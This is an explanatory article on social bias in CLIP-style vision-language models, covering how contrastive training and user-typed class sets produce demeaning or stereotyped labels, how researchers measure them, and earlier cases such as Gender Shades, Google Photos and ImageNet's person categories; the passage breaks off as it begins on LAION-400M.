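# Social bias in contrastive vision-language models and the effect of user-written classes

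## What is a contrastive vision-language model, and what counts as social bias in it?

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that developers train together so that a picture and its caption get similar outputs. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Users can sort pictures into categories by typing the category names, without training the model further, and can search a collection of pictures with a phrase.

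Many of those pictures show people. A model of this kind has a social bias when its output for a picture of a person depends on the social group the person appears to belong to, in a way that demeans or stereotypes that group or serves it worse. The bias a user sees depends on both the associations the model learned from its training data and the categories the user typed.

### How CLIP learns

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the two networks as encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The model measures how well a picture and a sentence match by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and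 0 when they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches. OpenAI used batches of N = 32,768 image-caption pairs, and for each batch the computer works out the similarity of every image with every caption, which makes over a billion combinations. Only N of these are real pairs. Each training step adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of the real pairs go up and those of the N² − N mismatched combinations go down. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is the symmetric cross-entropy loss, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write in this form:

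$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so $x_i\cdot y_i$ is their cosine similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i from all the images. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it penalizes poor matching. "Symmetric" refers to the two directions, image to caption and caption to image. The factor t controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns t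 during training, starting from about 14, and OpenAI capped it at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

The formula contains no variable for race, gender or any other attribute of a person. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) conclude that whatever CLIP learns about social groups must come from the captions. The loss treats the caption that appeared with a picture on the web as correct, whether it is accurate or insulting, and every other caption in the batch as wrong. Zhai and colleagues call the second assumption noisy, since a batch of 32,768 may well contain two photographs that the same caption would fit.

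OpenAI had first tried a model that predicts the caption word by word, using a language model with 63 million parameters. It took three times as long to learn to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a simpler system that predicted only which words a caption contained. Replacing that simpler prediction with the matching task made learning another four times as efficient. But CLIP can only rank the texts that somebody supplies, whereas a captioning model can produce its own description.

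### From a typed word to a label

Zero-shot classification is sorting images into classes given only as text, with no training examples for those classes. For example, a user might want to sort photographs into "doctor", "nurse" and "dog". These three words are the class set, the full list from which the model must choose.

The user's software first puts each word into a prompt template, a sentence such as "a photo of a {class}". Captions on the web are seldom a single word, and a single word can be ambiguous: Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which is a breed of dog and also an athlete. On ImageNet the plain template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names. The text encoder then turns the three sentences into three embeddings, the image encoder turns the photograph into another, and the software computes the three cosine similarities. It multiplies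 each by t, which is about 100 in the finished model, and passes the results through the softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{100\,\cos(x,\,y_k)}}{\sum_{l}e^{100\,\cos(x,\,y_l)}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The raw similarities are lower than one might expect. In a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found that the similarity between an image and its correct label was most often around 0.25. With invented numbers of that size, the calculation for one photograph looks like this:

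| Class | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.25 | 25 | 73.1% |
| nurse | 0.24 | 24 | 26.9% |
| dog | 0.18 | 18 | 0.07% |

A similarity gap of 0.01 makes "doctor" 2.7 times as probable as "nurse", so a weak association between women's faces and the word "nurse" can determine the label.

The softmax also depends only on the differences between the similarities. If all three values in the table were 0.10 lower, as they might be for a photograph of a teapot, the probabilities would be the same and the model would label the teapot a doctor. The model has no built-in "none of these" option. As Radford and colleagues put it, any developer can define a class "and the model will provide some result". Adding or removing a single class changes all the probabilities and sometimes the winning label. Radford and colleagues use the term "class design" for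 decisions about which classes to include and how to word them.

The makers of older image classifiers chose a fixed list of labels, often the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, collected labelled photographs for each, and trained a network whose last layer had one output per label. Even the large systems built just before CLIP had such lists; Radford and colleagues mention two, with 1,000 and 18,291 classes. A user who wanted another label had to find examples and train again. In CLIP, the embeddings of the typed sentences replace that last layer, so a user can make a new classifier by typing a new list. This matters for the study of bias because an auditor could go through all the labels of an older system, and its maker could delete an offensive one, whereas CLIP has no finite list to audit or prune.

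A later family of models, the best known of which is Google's SigLIP, replaces the softmax in training with a sigmoid function, which scores each image-text pair as a match or a mismatch independently of the other texts. The difference is often smaller when the models are used, because *BiCLIP* (2026) points out that people who classify images with SigLIP typically still apply a softmax over the candidate classes.

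*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes contrastive training as still the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations. Much of its use in 2026 is hidden inside larger systems. Language models that accept images commonly have a separate encoder that processes the images first. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 encoders, and stress in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. Google's open model Gemma 3 contains a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), and *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) uses SigLIP in an agent that navigates by written instructions.

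There are signs of a shift away from contrastive models. One of the five models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no image encoder, and *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) describes a move in multimodal search from CLIP and SigLIP towards systems built on vision-language models. In a chatbot, the language model also replaces CLIP's text encoder, and nobody has to type a set of classes. Findings about typed classes therefore apply most directly to zero-shot classification and image search, while findings about what the image encoder has learned may apply more widely.

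### Kinds of harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a system can wrong a social group. An allocational harm unfairly deprives group members of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, loan or home. A representational harm lies in how the system depicts or describes the group. It affects the standing of everyone in the group, including people whose photographs the system never processed.

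Almost all research on bias in CLIP concerns representational harm, since the model's output is a description. But a demeaning label can also lead to a denial of service. Radford and colleagues imagine someone giving CLIP pictures from a department store and asking it to pick out the shoplifters. A guard could then turn those people away at the door.

Denigration is the representational harm in which a person gets a demeaning label. Some labels, especially racial slurs, demean anyone they are applied to, while other words are harmless until they are applied to a particular picture. Katzman and colleagues cite the label "gorilla" on a photograph of Black people, which repeats a long history of likening Black people to apes. Labels such as "thief" or "criminal" are also denigrating, because nothing in a portrait can justify them.

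Researchers use different terms for labels that demean people. Katzman and colleagues use "demeaning" and include milder cases, such as the label "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) prefers "disparagement" because "denigration" carries a metaphor of blackening. Radford and colleagues kept "denigration", and later audits of CLIP have repeated their tests.

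A stereotype is an overgeneralised belief about the members of a group. Katzman and colleagues describe two ways an image-labelling system can perpetuate one. A system that assigns people to groups may tie a group to an activity, for example by labelling a woman on a snowboard as a man. A system that assigns other labels may tie a label to a feature that is common in one group, so that long hair makes "nurse" more likely and "doctor" less likely. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) also count positive and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, such as the idea of a "model minority".

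One image is enough to establish denigration, as when a model labels a photograph of a Black man "gorilla". Detecting a stereotype requires comparing the labels for many pictures of women with those for many pictures of men, because a woman labeled "nurse" in a single photograph may be a nurse.

Corvi and colleagues, writing about language models, distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects in the world, and reserve the word "harm" for effects that strengthen a social hierarchy. The same distinction applies to image labels. Measurements of CLIP count labels or compare embeddings, so they describe only the system's behaviour. Separate evidence is needed to show how much harm a given rate of bad labels does.

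### The test pictures and their labels

To compare groups, researchers need pictures of people labeled by group. The most common source is FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built because existing face collections consisted largely of white faces. It holds 108,501 faces, mostly cut from Flickr photographs, in two gender categories and seven similarly sized race categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

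The Chicago Face Database is a collection of studio portraits that psychologists made for research on how people perceive faces. The people in them are volunteers recruited in the United States, who stated their own race and gender. The portraits differ little in pose, lighting or clothing.

Al Sahili and colleagues describe PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association) as a dataset of 4,934 images of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices, laboratories and sports grounds. They list two gender labels, five ethno-racial labels, and 78 positive and 88 negative captions to test against the images.

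FairFace's race and gender labels record how other people perceived each face, which may differ from what the person would say. Three crowd workers judged each face from its appearance, and if at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if these workers disagreed as well. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the cases where its predictions differed from them. Al Sahili and colleagues call the race labels "self-identified", but the people in the photographs did not choose them. The procedure probably also favours faces that are easy to categorise, because it removed images on which the workers could not agree.

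Observers only partly agree on a person's race or ethnicity. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled the same 648 images by race or ethnicity. Their agreement was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. An automatic classifier agreed with the human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.638, so much of the uncertainty lies in the categories themselves. There was no confusion between male and female, although the gender labels had no option for people who are neither.

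Researchers also dispute the choice of categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the United States census categories, treated Latino as a race recognizable from a face, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Radford and colleagues objected that leaving out whole groups in effect erases them, and said they used the FairFace categories only to allow comparison with earlier work. Katzman and colleagues consider inferring social groups from appearance a harm in itself, because it presents contested and changing categories as natural facts.

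Girrbach and colleagues accept most of this but still defend using perceived labels in research on bias. They study the stereotypes that a model attaches to appearances, so the relevant variable is how a person looks to others. The defence seems sound for comparing groups on average. It does not justify treating the label as a fact about the individual in the picture, and it does not settle whether the findings would be different with other categories.

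### Unequal errors and unequal associations

If each image has a group label and a correct answer, a researcher can check whether the model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on FairFace and found that it matched the gender label in more than 95% of cases in every race category. It matched the race label for 58.3% of images in the White category, compared with 91.3% of images in the other six categories combined.

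A researcher can also ask whether the model associates different ideas with different groups. There may be no right answer to compare against, because no face is correctly "criminal" or "friendly". Where right answers exist, a model may give them and still treat groups differently. Katzman and colleagues describe labelling systems that tend to label men by profession and women by their looks. Even if every label were accurate, this pattern would suggest that men matter for their work and women for their appearance.

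A model that does well on tests of error may still make biased associations. When Radford and colleagues added animal labels to the list of classes, the CLIP model that had done well on gender gave those labels to faces in the Black category more often than to faces in any other group. Direct tests of association give the model loaded words and record which groups' images it matches them with. Tests for denigration use animal names and terms for criminals. To test for stereotypes, Al Sahili and colleagues use the prompt "photo of a <trait> person" with adjectives from two dimensions in social psychology: communion, which covers warmth and friendliness, and agency, which covers competence and drive.

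### Three measures

The simplest summary of such a test is the harm rate, the share of all images that receive a harmful label:

$$\text{harm rate}=\frac{\text{images with a harmful label}}{\text{all images}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 portraits, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and labels 60 people in group A and 40 in group B "criminal". The harm rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. This rate doesn't measure how the harm is divided between the groups. It would still be 10% if all 100 people labeled "criminal" were in group A.

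Max Skew measures the disparity. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the share of each group that gets the label. Al Sahili and colleagues take the difference between the two shares, divide it once by each, and keep the larger result:

$$\text{Max Skew}=\max\left(\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_A}\right)$$

In the example, the shares are 12% and 8%. The difference of 4 points is 0.5 of the smaller share and 0.33 of the larger. The skew is the larger of these two ratios, 0.5, which means that people in group A get the label 50% more often. Equal treatment gives a skew of 0, and there is no upper limit. For race, FairFace has 21 possible pairs of groups, and Al Sahili and colleagues calculate the skew for each pair and report the average.

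Max Skew is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how common the label is. Shares of 0.12% and 0.08% give the same 0.5 as shares of 12% and 8%, although the harm is a hundred times rarer. The formula is also undefined when one share is zero. A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other, which is a good reason to report both, as Al Sahili and colleagues do.

Harm rate and Max Skew both start from the winning label, so they describe a model together with a particular class set. The association score works on the embeddings and needs no competing classes. For a text c, a set F of images of women and a set M of images of men, Girrbach and colleagues define it as

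$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{standard deviation of}\ \cos(w,c)\ \text{over all}\ w\in F\cup M}$$

If the text "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.26 to the images of women and 0.25 to the images of men, and its similarities to all the images together have a standard deviation of 0.02, the score is (0.26 − 0.25) / 0.02 = 0.5. The score is positive when the text is closer to the images of women and negative when it is closer to the images of men. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores for different words comparable, since the similarities may be more spread out for one word than for another.

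In this example, an association may or may not affect the labels. After multiplication by 100, a similarity gap of 0.01 between the groups makes "nurse" about 2.7 times as likely for one group relative to any competing class whose similarity is the same for both. If "nurse" and "doctor" are nearly tied, the gap will change the label on many pictures. If another class fits every picture much better than either, such as "person in uniform" for hospital portraits, the model may never choose "nurse". Counting labels would then show no disparity, even though the association score is unchanged.

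## Which biases of earlier image-recognition systems does CLIP repeat?

When labelling portraits of politicians, CLIP attaches words about appearance more often to women and words for high-status jobs more often to men, a pattern researchers had already found in commercial image-labelling services. It does not repeat, at least on the same scale, the large accuracy gaps that an earlier audit found between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. OpenAI modelled its tests on these earlier studies.

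### Error rates by skin tone and gender

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In the two existing test collections they examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, which made the collections a poor guide to how well such services work on people with dark skin. They therefore gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

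The table gives the percentage of each group that the services assigned to the wrong gender in April and May 2017.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of each service's mistakes. A buyer who saw only the last column might have thought the services good enough for general use.

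The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The services still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and no more than 1.6% of lighter-skinned women or men. But Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin colour itself may not be the cause, because it may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They could not test this because none of the companies said what data it had used.

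### Google Photos and the "gorilla" label

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, on longer-term plans for better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of "words to be careful about in photos of people".

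*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) found the block still in place eight years later. Reporters put 44 pictures of people, animals and objects into several photo apps and searched them. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. Apple's app gave the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, which has the word printed on the roll. Both apps could find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys did not outweigh the risk of harm.

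Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test the app before its release. Their account is better evidence than outsiders usually get, but it relies on memory. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists other possible causes of such labels, including racist tagging by the people who prepared the training pictures, and concludes that nobody can determine which cause is responsible without an independent audit.

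### Offensive categories in datasets

Other demeaning labels came into image recognition from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling it in 1985. It groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table.

In 2006, researchers at MIT built the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for pictures to match the words in WordNet. According to *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*, the words they searched for included WordNet's slurs. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) drew attention to the result in *Large Image Datasets*. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the dataset held nearly 2,000 images labelled with one racial slur, and others with labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester". Its creators took it offline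 in 2020, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

ImageNet's makers also took their categories from WordNet, in 2009. They found candidate pictures through search engines and paid crowd workers to remove those that did not fit. The full collection grew to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which were categories of people. (The 1,000-class version that most researchers use has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.) The makers had dropped every category that WordNet's definition marked as offensive, but many offensive categories had no such mark. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, mention "bastard" and "redneck", as well as categories that nobody could recognise from a photograph, such as "epileptic" and "monolingual".

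Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included some of ImageNet's original makers, then reviewed the list in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They asked 12 graduate students to flag categories that are offensive in any context, such as slurs, and categories that are offensive when misapplied, such as religions and sexual orientations. The Art Newspaper (2019) gives the number of each. Crowd workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining word brings an image to mind. The team wanted to drop words that scored low, because a dataset can illustrate them only with stereotypes. The pictures for "Bahamian", for instance, mostly showed people in festive costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

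| Decision | Categories of people |
|---|---|
| Removed as offensive in any context | 438 |
| Removed as offensive in some contexts | 1,155 |
| Removed as not visual enough | 1,081 |
| Kept | 158 |
| Total before the review | 2,832 |

ImageNet (2021) announced in March of that year that it had carried out the removal. Its notice gives the number of filtered categories as 2,702, but the correct number is probably 2,674, because the total number of categories fell by that many, from 21,841 to 19,167. The figure of 2,674 also follows from the table, and Luccioni and Crawford give the same number.

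The clean-up had less effect than these numbers suggest. Many images had more than one label, and Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from deleted categories that remained in the dataset under another label, including some from "cover girl" that were now under "G-string". They also examined 65 published models trained on the large version of ImageNet. Twenty of these dated from after the clean-up, but only one used the cleaned data. The others used old copies or companies' private variants.

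### Why deleting labels does not work for CLIP

ImageNet's maintainers and Google Photos' developers both addressed the problem by deleting labels from a fixed list. Once a developer removes "gorilla", the classifier can no longer apply that label to a person, but it also can't apply it to a gorilla.

Switching off a label may leave the rest of what the network has learned unchanged. Reporters from The New York Times also tried Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a picture. Given a picture of a gorilla, it didn't name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. Apparently the underlying model could recognise gorillas, and Google had only switched off the label.

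CLIP has no fixed list of classes to delete from, so a user who types "alcoholic" gets a score for "alcoholic" even if someone has removed the word from a dataset. A company running an image search can refuse certain queries, but it would have to think of synonyms, misspellings, other languages and descriptions such as "a person who drinks too much". Someone who has downloaded the model can ignore the company's list. Commercial photo search has also moved towards free text. Google now lets people search their pictures with everyday phrases such as "Alice and me laughing".

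Yang and colleagues could delete all 1,155 categories that offend only in some contexts, because an object-recognition dataset loses little without labels for people's religions. Nobody can make that decision once for all users of CLIP. Someone sorting wildlife photographs needs the class "gorilla", but the same class is dangerous when someone is sorting portraits, and the model's developer does not know which kind of photographs a user is sorting.

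### Labels that are correct and biased at once

Deleting offensive words also doesn't address bias in labels that are inoffensive and true. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues looked for this bias in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020) by giving official portraits of the members of the 115th United States Congress to three commercial labelling services (Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision). The people in the portraits have the same job, wear business clothes, face the camera and mostly sit in front of a plain background, so what the pictures show can't easily explain any large difference between the labels for women and for men.

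Most of the analysis concerns Google's service, starting with its accuracy. Schwemmer and colleagues had also collected 198,170 images that the same politicians had posted on Twitter. Crowd workers looked at 9,250 of these, each with five possible labels, some from Google and some taken at random from other pictures. The workers usually accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones. They also agreed with a label more often when Google's confidence score for it was higher.

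The service detected women less reliably than men. It detected a woman in 75.5% of the congresswomen's portraits and a man in 85.8% of the congressmen's. In the Twitter images, it detected 25.8% of the women the crowd workers saw and 45.3% of the men. It rarely reported people who were absent, so nearly all of the bias in this part of the test came from missing people who were present.

The choice of labels is harder to judge. Thousands of true things could be said of any photograph, and Google returned about five per image for the Twitter pictures. A service can thus pick different true labels for different groups. Schwemmer and colleagues call a service unbiased if, among pictures with the same content, it returns a label equally often for women and for men:

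$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{content},\ \text{woman})=P(\text{label}\mid\text{content},\ \text{man})$$

By one count, women in the portraits were at most 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but Google gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men.

Schwemmer and colleagues then sorted all the labels into types and estimated the average number of each type per portrait, adjusting for race, age and party. They estimated that women received 5.3 labels about the body and physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3 labels about occupations, compared with 4.7 for men. For example, Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard got "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair", while Senator Steve Daines got "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google gave more often to women.

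The other two services showed similar biases. Amazon's service labelled men "attorney" and "executive" and women "teen", "girl" and "kid", though nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that contained neither.

Those last labels are plain mistakes that a test of accuracy would catch, but it would miss most of Google's. Roybal-Allard does have black hair, and Daines may well be a businessperson. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that labels can be correct and biased at the same time, because the bias lies in which true labels the service returns. This can mislead researchers who rely on the labels. Images that congresswomen tweeted received the label "girl" about three times as often as images that congressmen tweeted. The women may be posting pictures of themselves, but a researcher could infer from the labels that they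 post more pictures of children.

Some differences in the labels are weak evidence of bias. Google's service labelled more than 90% of congresswomen and fewer than 25% of congressmen as smiling, while Schwemmer and colleagues counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. But they advise against using this label to measure bias, because they found many of the expressions borderline and observers disagree about what counts as a smile.

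### The same test on CLIP

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar experiment on photographs of members of Congress. They used two class sets, one listing 300 occupations and the other combining all the labels that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services had returned for the images.

CLIP normally assigns each picture one class, whereas the commercial services return several labels. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept every label whose probability was above a cut-off, and compared cut-offs of 0.5% and 4%. If the probabilities over 300 occupations add up to 100%, as many as 199 labels can exceed the 0.5% cut-off for one picture, compared with at most 24 for the 4% cut-off. An even spread would give each occupation 0.33%.

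In terms of the embeddings, the two cut-offs are close together. A label at 4% is eight times as probable as a label at 0.5%. Since CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before it turns them into probabilities, the difference in cosine similarity between the two labels is only

$$\frac{\ln 8}{100}\approx 0.021$$

The table shows the labels that Agarwal and colleagues report.

| Class set | Cut-off | Women | Men |
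|---|---|---|---|
| 300 occupations | 4% | "lawmaker", "legislator", "congressman" among the most probable | the same |
| 300 occupations | 0.5% | "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appear | "prisoner" and "mobster" also appear |
| The services' labels | 4% | more often "brown hair", "blonde", "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader", "judge" | more often "executive", "doctor" |
| The services' labels | 0.5% | words about looks still mostly for women | more often "suit", "tie" |

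With the list of occupations, the higher cut-off hid the stereotypes because CLIP gave most of the probability to the correct label for both women and men. "Nanny" and "mobster" appeared only among the weaker labels, where the overall quality was also worse, so a user who reads only the top label would never see them. Image search could still reveal these stereotypes, because it ranks pictures by how well they match the query and doesn't compare that query with other labels such as "lawmaker". A search for "housekeeper" in a collection of official portraits might put women at the top. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to take the weaker labels seriously.

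The services' labels gave a skewed result even at 4%. Only four occupations went more often to women, and three of them were terms for television newsreaders. The fourth, "judge", does not fit the stereotype. At 0.5%, the words most typical of men changed from jobs to clothes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this was because job labels such as "executive" and "military person", which CLIP had not used for women at 4%, now appeared for both genders and so no longer distinguished men. But the descriptive words that CLIP used for women remained uncommon for men.

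This result may not match the earlier study closely, for two reasons. First, Agarwal and colleagues give examples from the 300 occupations but do not say how many pictures received each label, so the examples don't show how strong the association is. Second, the other class set uses the commercial services' vocabulary. Schwemmer and colleagues noticed that "bald" and "short hair" were missing from the labels that Google returned for the portraits. If the combined list has few words for men's looks, CLIP could hardly have described men by their looks, whatever it had learned. This problem doesn't affect the result for "nanny" and "mobster", because the occupations did not come from the services.

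### Better accuracy, similar associations

OpenAI found that CLIP's accuracy at classifying gender varied little across the 14 combinations of race and gender in FairFace. It ranged from 95.3% for White women to 98.3% for the highest-scoring group, and was 97.1% for Black women. The largest gap between any two groups was 3 percentage points, compared with 34.4 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in IBM's service in 2017.

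These figures measure progress only roughly, because FairFace sorts people by perceived race and consists mostly of faces from Flickr, while Buolamwini and Gebru sorted official portraits by skin type. Still, a gap as large as theirs would probably have been visible in the FairFace results, and it was not. The improvement is also not unique to CLIP. The FairFace project's own classifier, an ordinary one with fixed outputs, scored 94.2% on images in the White category and 94.4% on all the others together.

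The congressional photographs allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI used them to test both gender classification and the labels CLIP attaches to people. CLIP identified the gender of every person correctly, but it still attached "brown hair" more to the women and "executive" more to the men. Perfect accuracy on gender need not prevent stereotyped labels, because the image encoder has to represent the features that distinguish women from men in photographs, and a word such as "nanny" can match those features as easily as "woman" can.

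### Three meanings of "inherit"

Agarwal and colleagues write that CLIP "can inherit biases found in prior computer vision systems". The word "inherit" could stand for three different claims.

Saying that CLIP repeats an older system's bias can mean three things. The weakest claim is that both show the same pattern, such as describing women by their looks. A stronger claim is that the pattern has a common source: each system learned it separately from similar material, such as web pages that comment on women's hair and men's jobs. The strongest claim is direct descent, in which the newer system reuses something from the older one, such as a list of categories, a set of labelled images, or a trained network. The slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images are a traceable case of direct descent, because the dataset's makers used words from WordNet as search terms.

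In the experiment on Congress, Agarwal and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with those Schwemmer and colleagues had reported for the commercial services. The comparison shows only that the pattern is the same. The labels would look alike whether CLIP learned from an older system's output, CLIP and the services learned from a common source, or the cause was something else. Agarwal and colleagues did not train CLIP on different captions to see whether the pattern went away, or trace any of its training data to an older system. Outsiders could not trace the data either, because OpenAI did not publish it and, as Schwemmer and colleagues point out, only some Google employees know what data went into Google's service.

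The second class set consists of the services' own labels, but Agarwal and colleagues supplied them after CLIP had finished training. The labels limited the answers CLIP could give without changing what it had learned, so they are not a link between the systems.

CLIP gave animal labels most often to faces in the Black category. This resembles the Google Photos case of 2015, but the two errors may have had different causes. Former Google employees blamed a shortage of photographs of Black people, while CLIP might have learned the association from racist captions.

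CLIP's gender stereotypes more plausibly come from a source it shares with earlier systems than from those systems directly, since it learned from captions on the open web, but the evidence for this has to come from studies of training data. A developer could avoid bias inherited directly from an older dataset or network by leaving that component out, but would probably get bias from a shared source again even when using new web pictures and no older components.

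## How do biases get from web data into the model?

CLIP learns most of its associations about people from the words that accompany their pictures on the web. The evidence is best for gender. In models trained on the public dataset LAION-400M, the share of women in the pictures captioned with a word explains more than half of the variation between words in how strongly the model links them with women or men. Biases can also come from older datasets and models, because developers used WordNet to collect image-text pairs for training and later used CLIP to select them. Researchers have documented this reuse well but measured little of its effect.

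### How the loss picks up co-occurrence

The contrastive loss rewards the model for using anything visible in a picture that helps to match it with its caption. Take the half of the loss that starts from a caption and looks for the right image. If training could adjust the caption's embedding directly, each step would move it in the direction

$$x_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_j\,x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the caption's own image and $q_j$ is the probability that the model currently gives to image j of being the match. The caption moves towards its own image and away from the average of the images that the model considers likely. In practice, training adjusts the weights of the text encoder, so a change made for one caption containing "nurse" carries over to other captions with that word.

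Suppose that women appear in 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse" but in only half of all pictures. Early in training, the model cannot yet match pictures to "nurse", so the average it subtracts is half women, while the images it adds are 80% women. The subtraction cancels what the two have in common and leaves a direction towards the features that distinguish pictures of women from pictures of men. The word's embedding moves in that direction until the model predicts a woman for 80% of "nurse" captions.

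A model flexible enough to fit its data perfectly would end up with similarities of

$$t\,x\cdot y=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Here P(x, y) is the probability that image x and caption y occur together, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if the web paired images and captions at random. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. In a toy world where pictures differ only in whether they show a woman or a man, "nurse" accompanies women 1.6 times as often as chance would predict (0.8/0.5) and men 0.4 times as often (0.2/0.5). With t at 100, the gap in cosine similarity is

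$$\frac{\ln(1.6/0.4)}{100}\approx 0.014$$

which makes "nurse" four times as probable for a woman as for a man, relative to a class that fits both equally well.

Real pictures also contain clues such as uniforms and hospital beds, so a person's gender matters only as far as it adds to them. A portrait with a plain background has few other clues, so gender may matter more.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

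Since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, most replications use open datasets, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. The most common come from LAION, which publishes large collections of links to web images. The captions in LAION-400M are alt text, the description that a web page's code attaches to an image. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, but many site owners write it to attract search engines.

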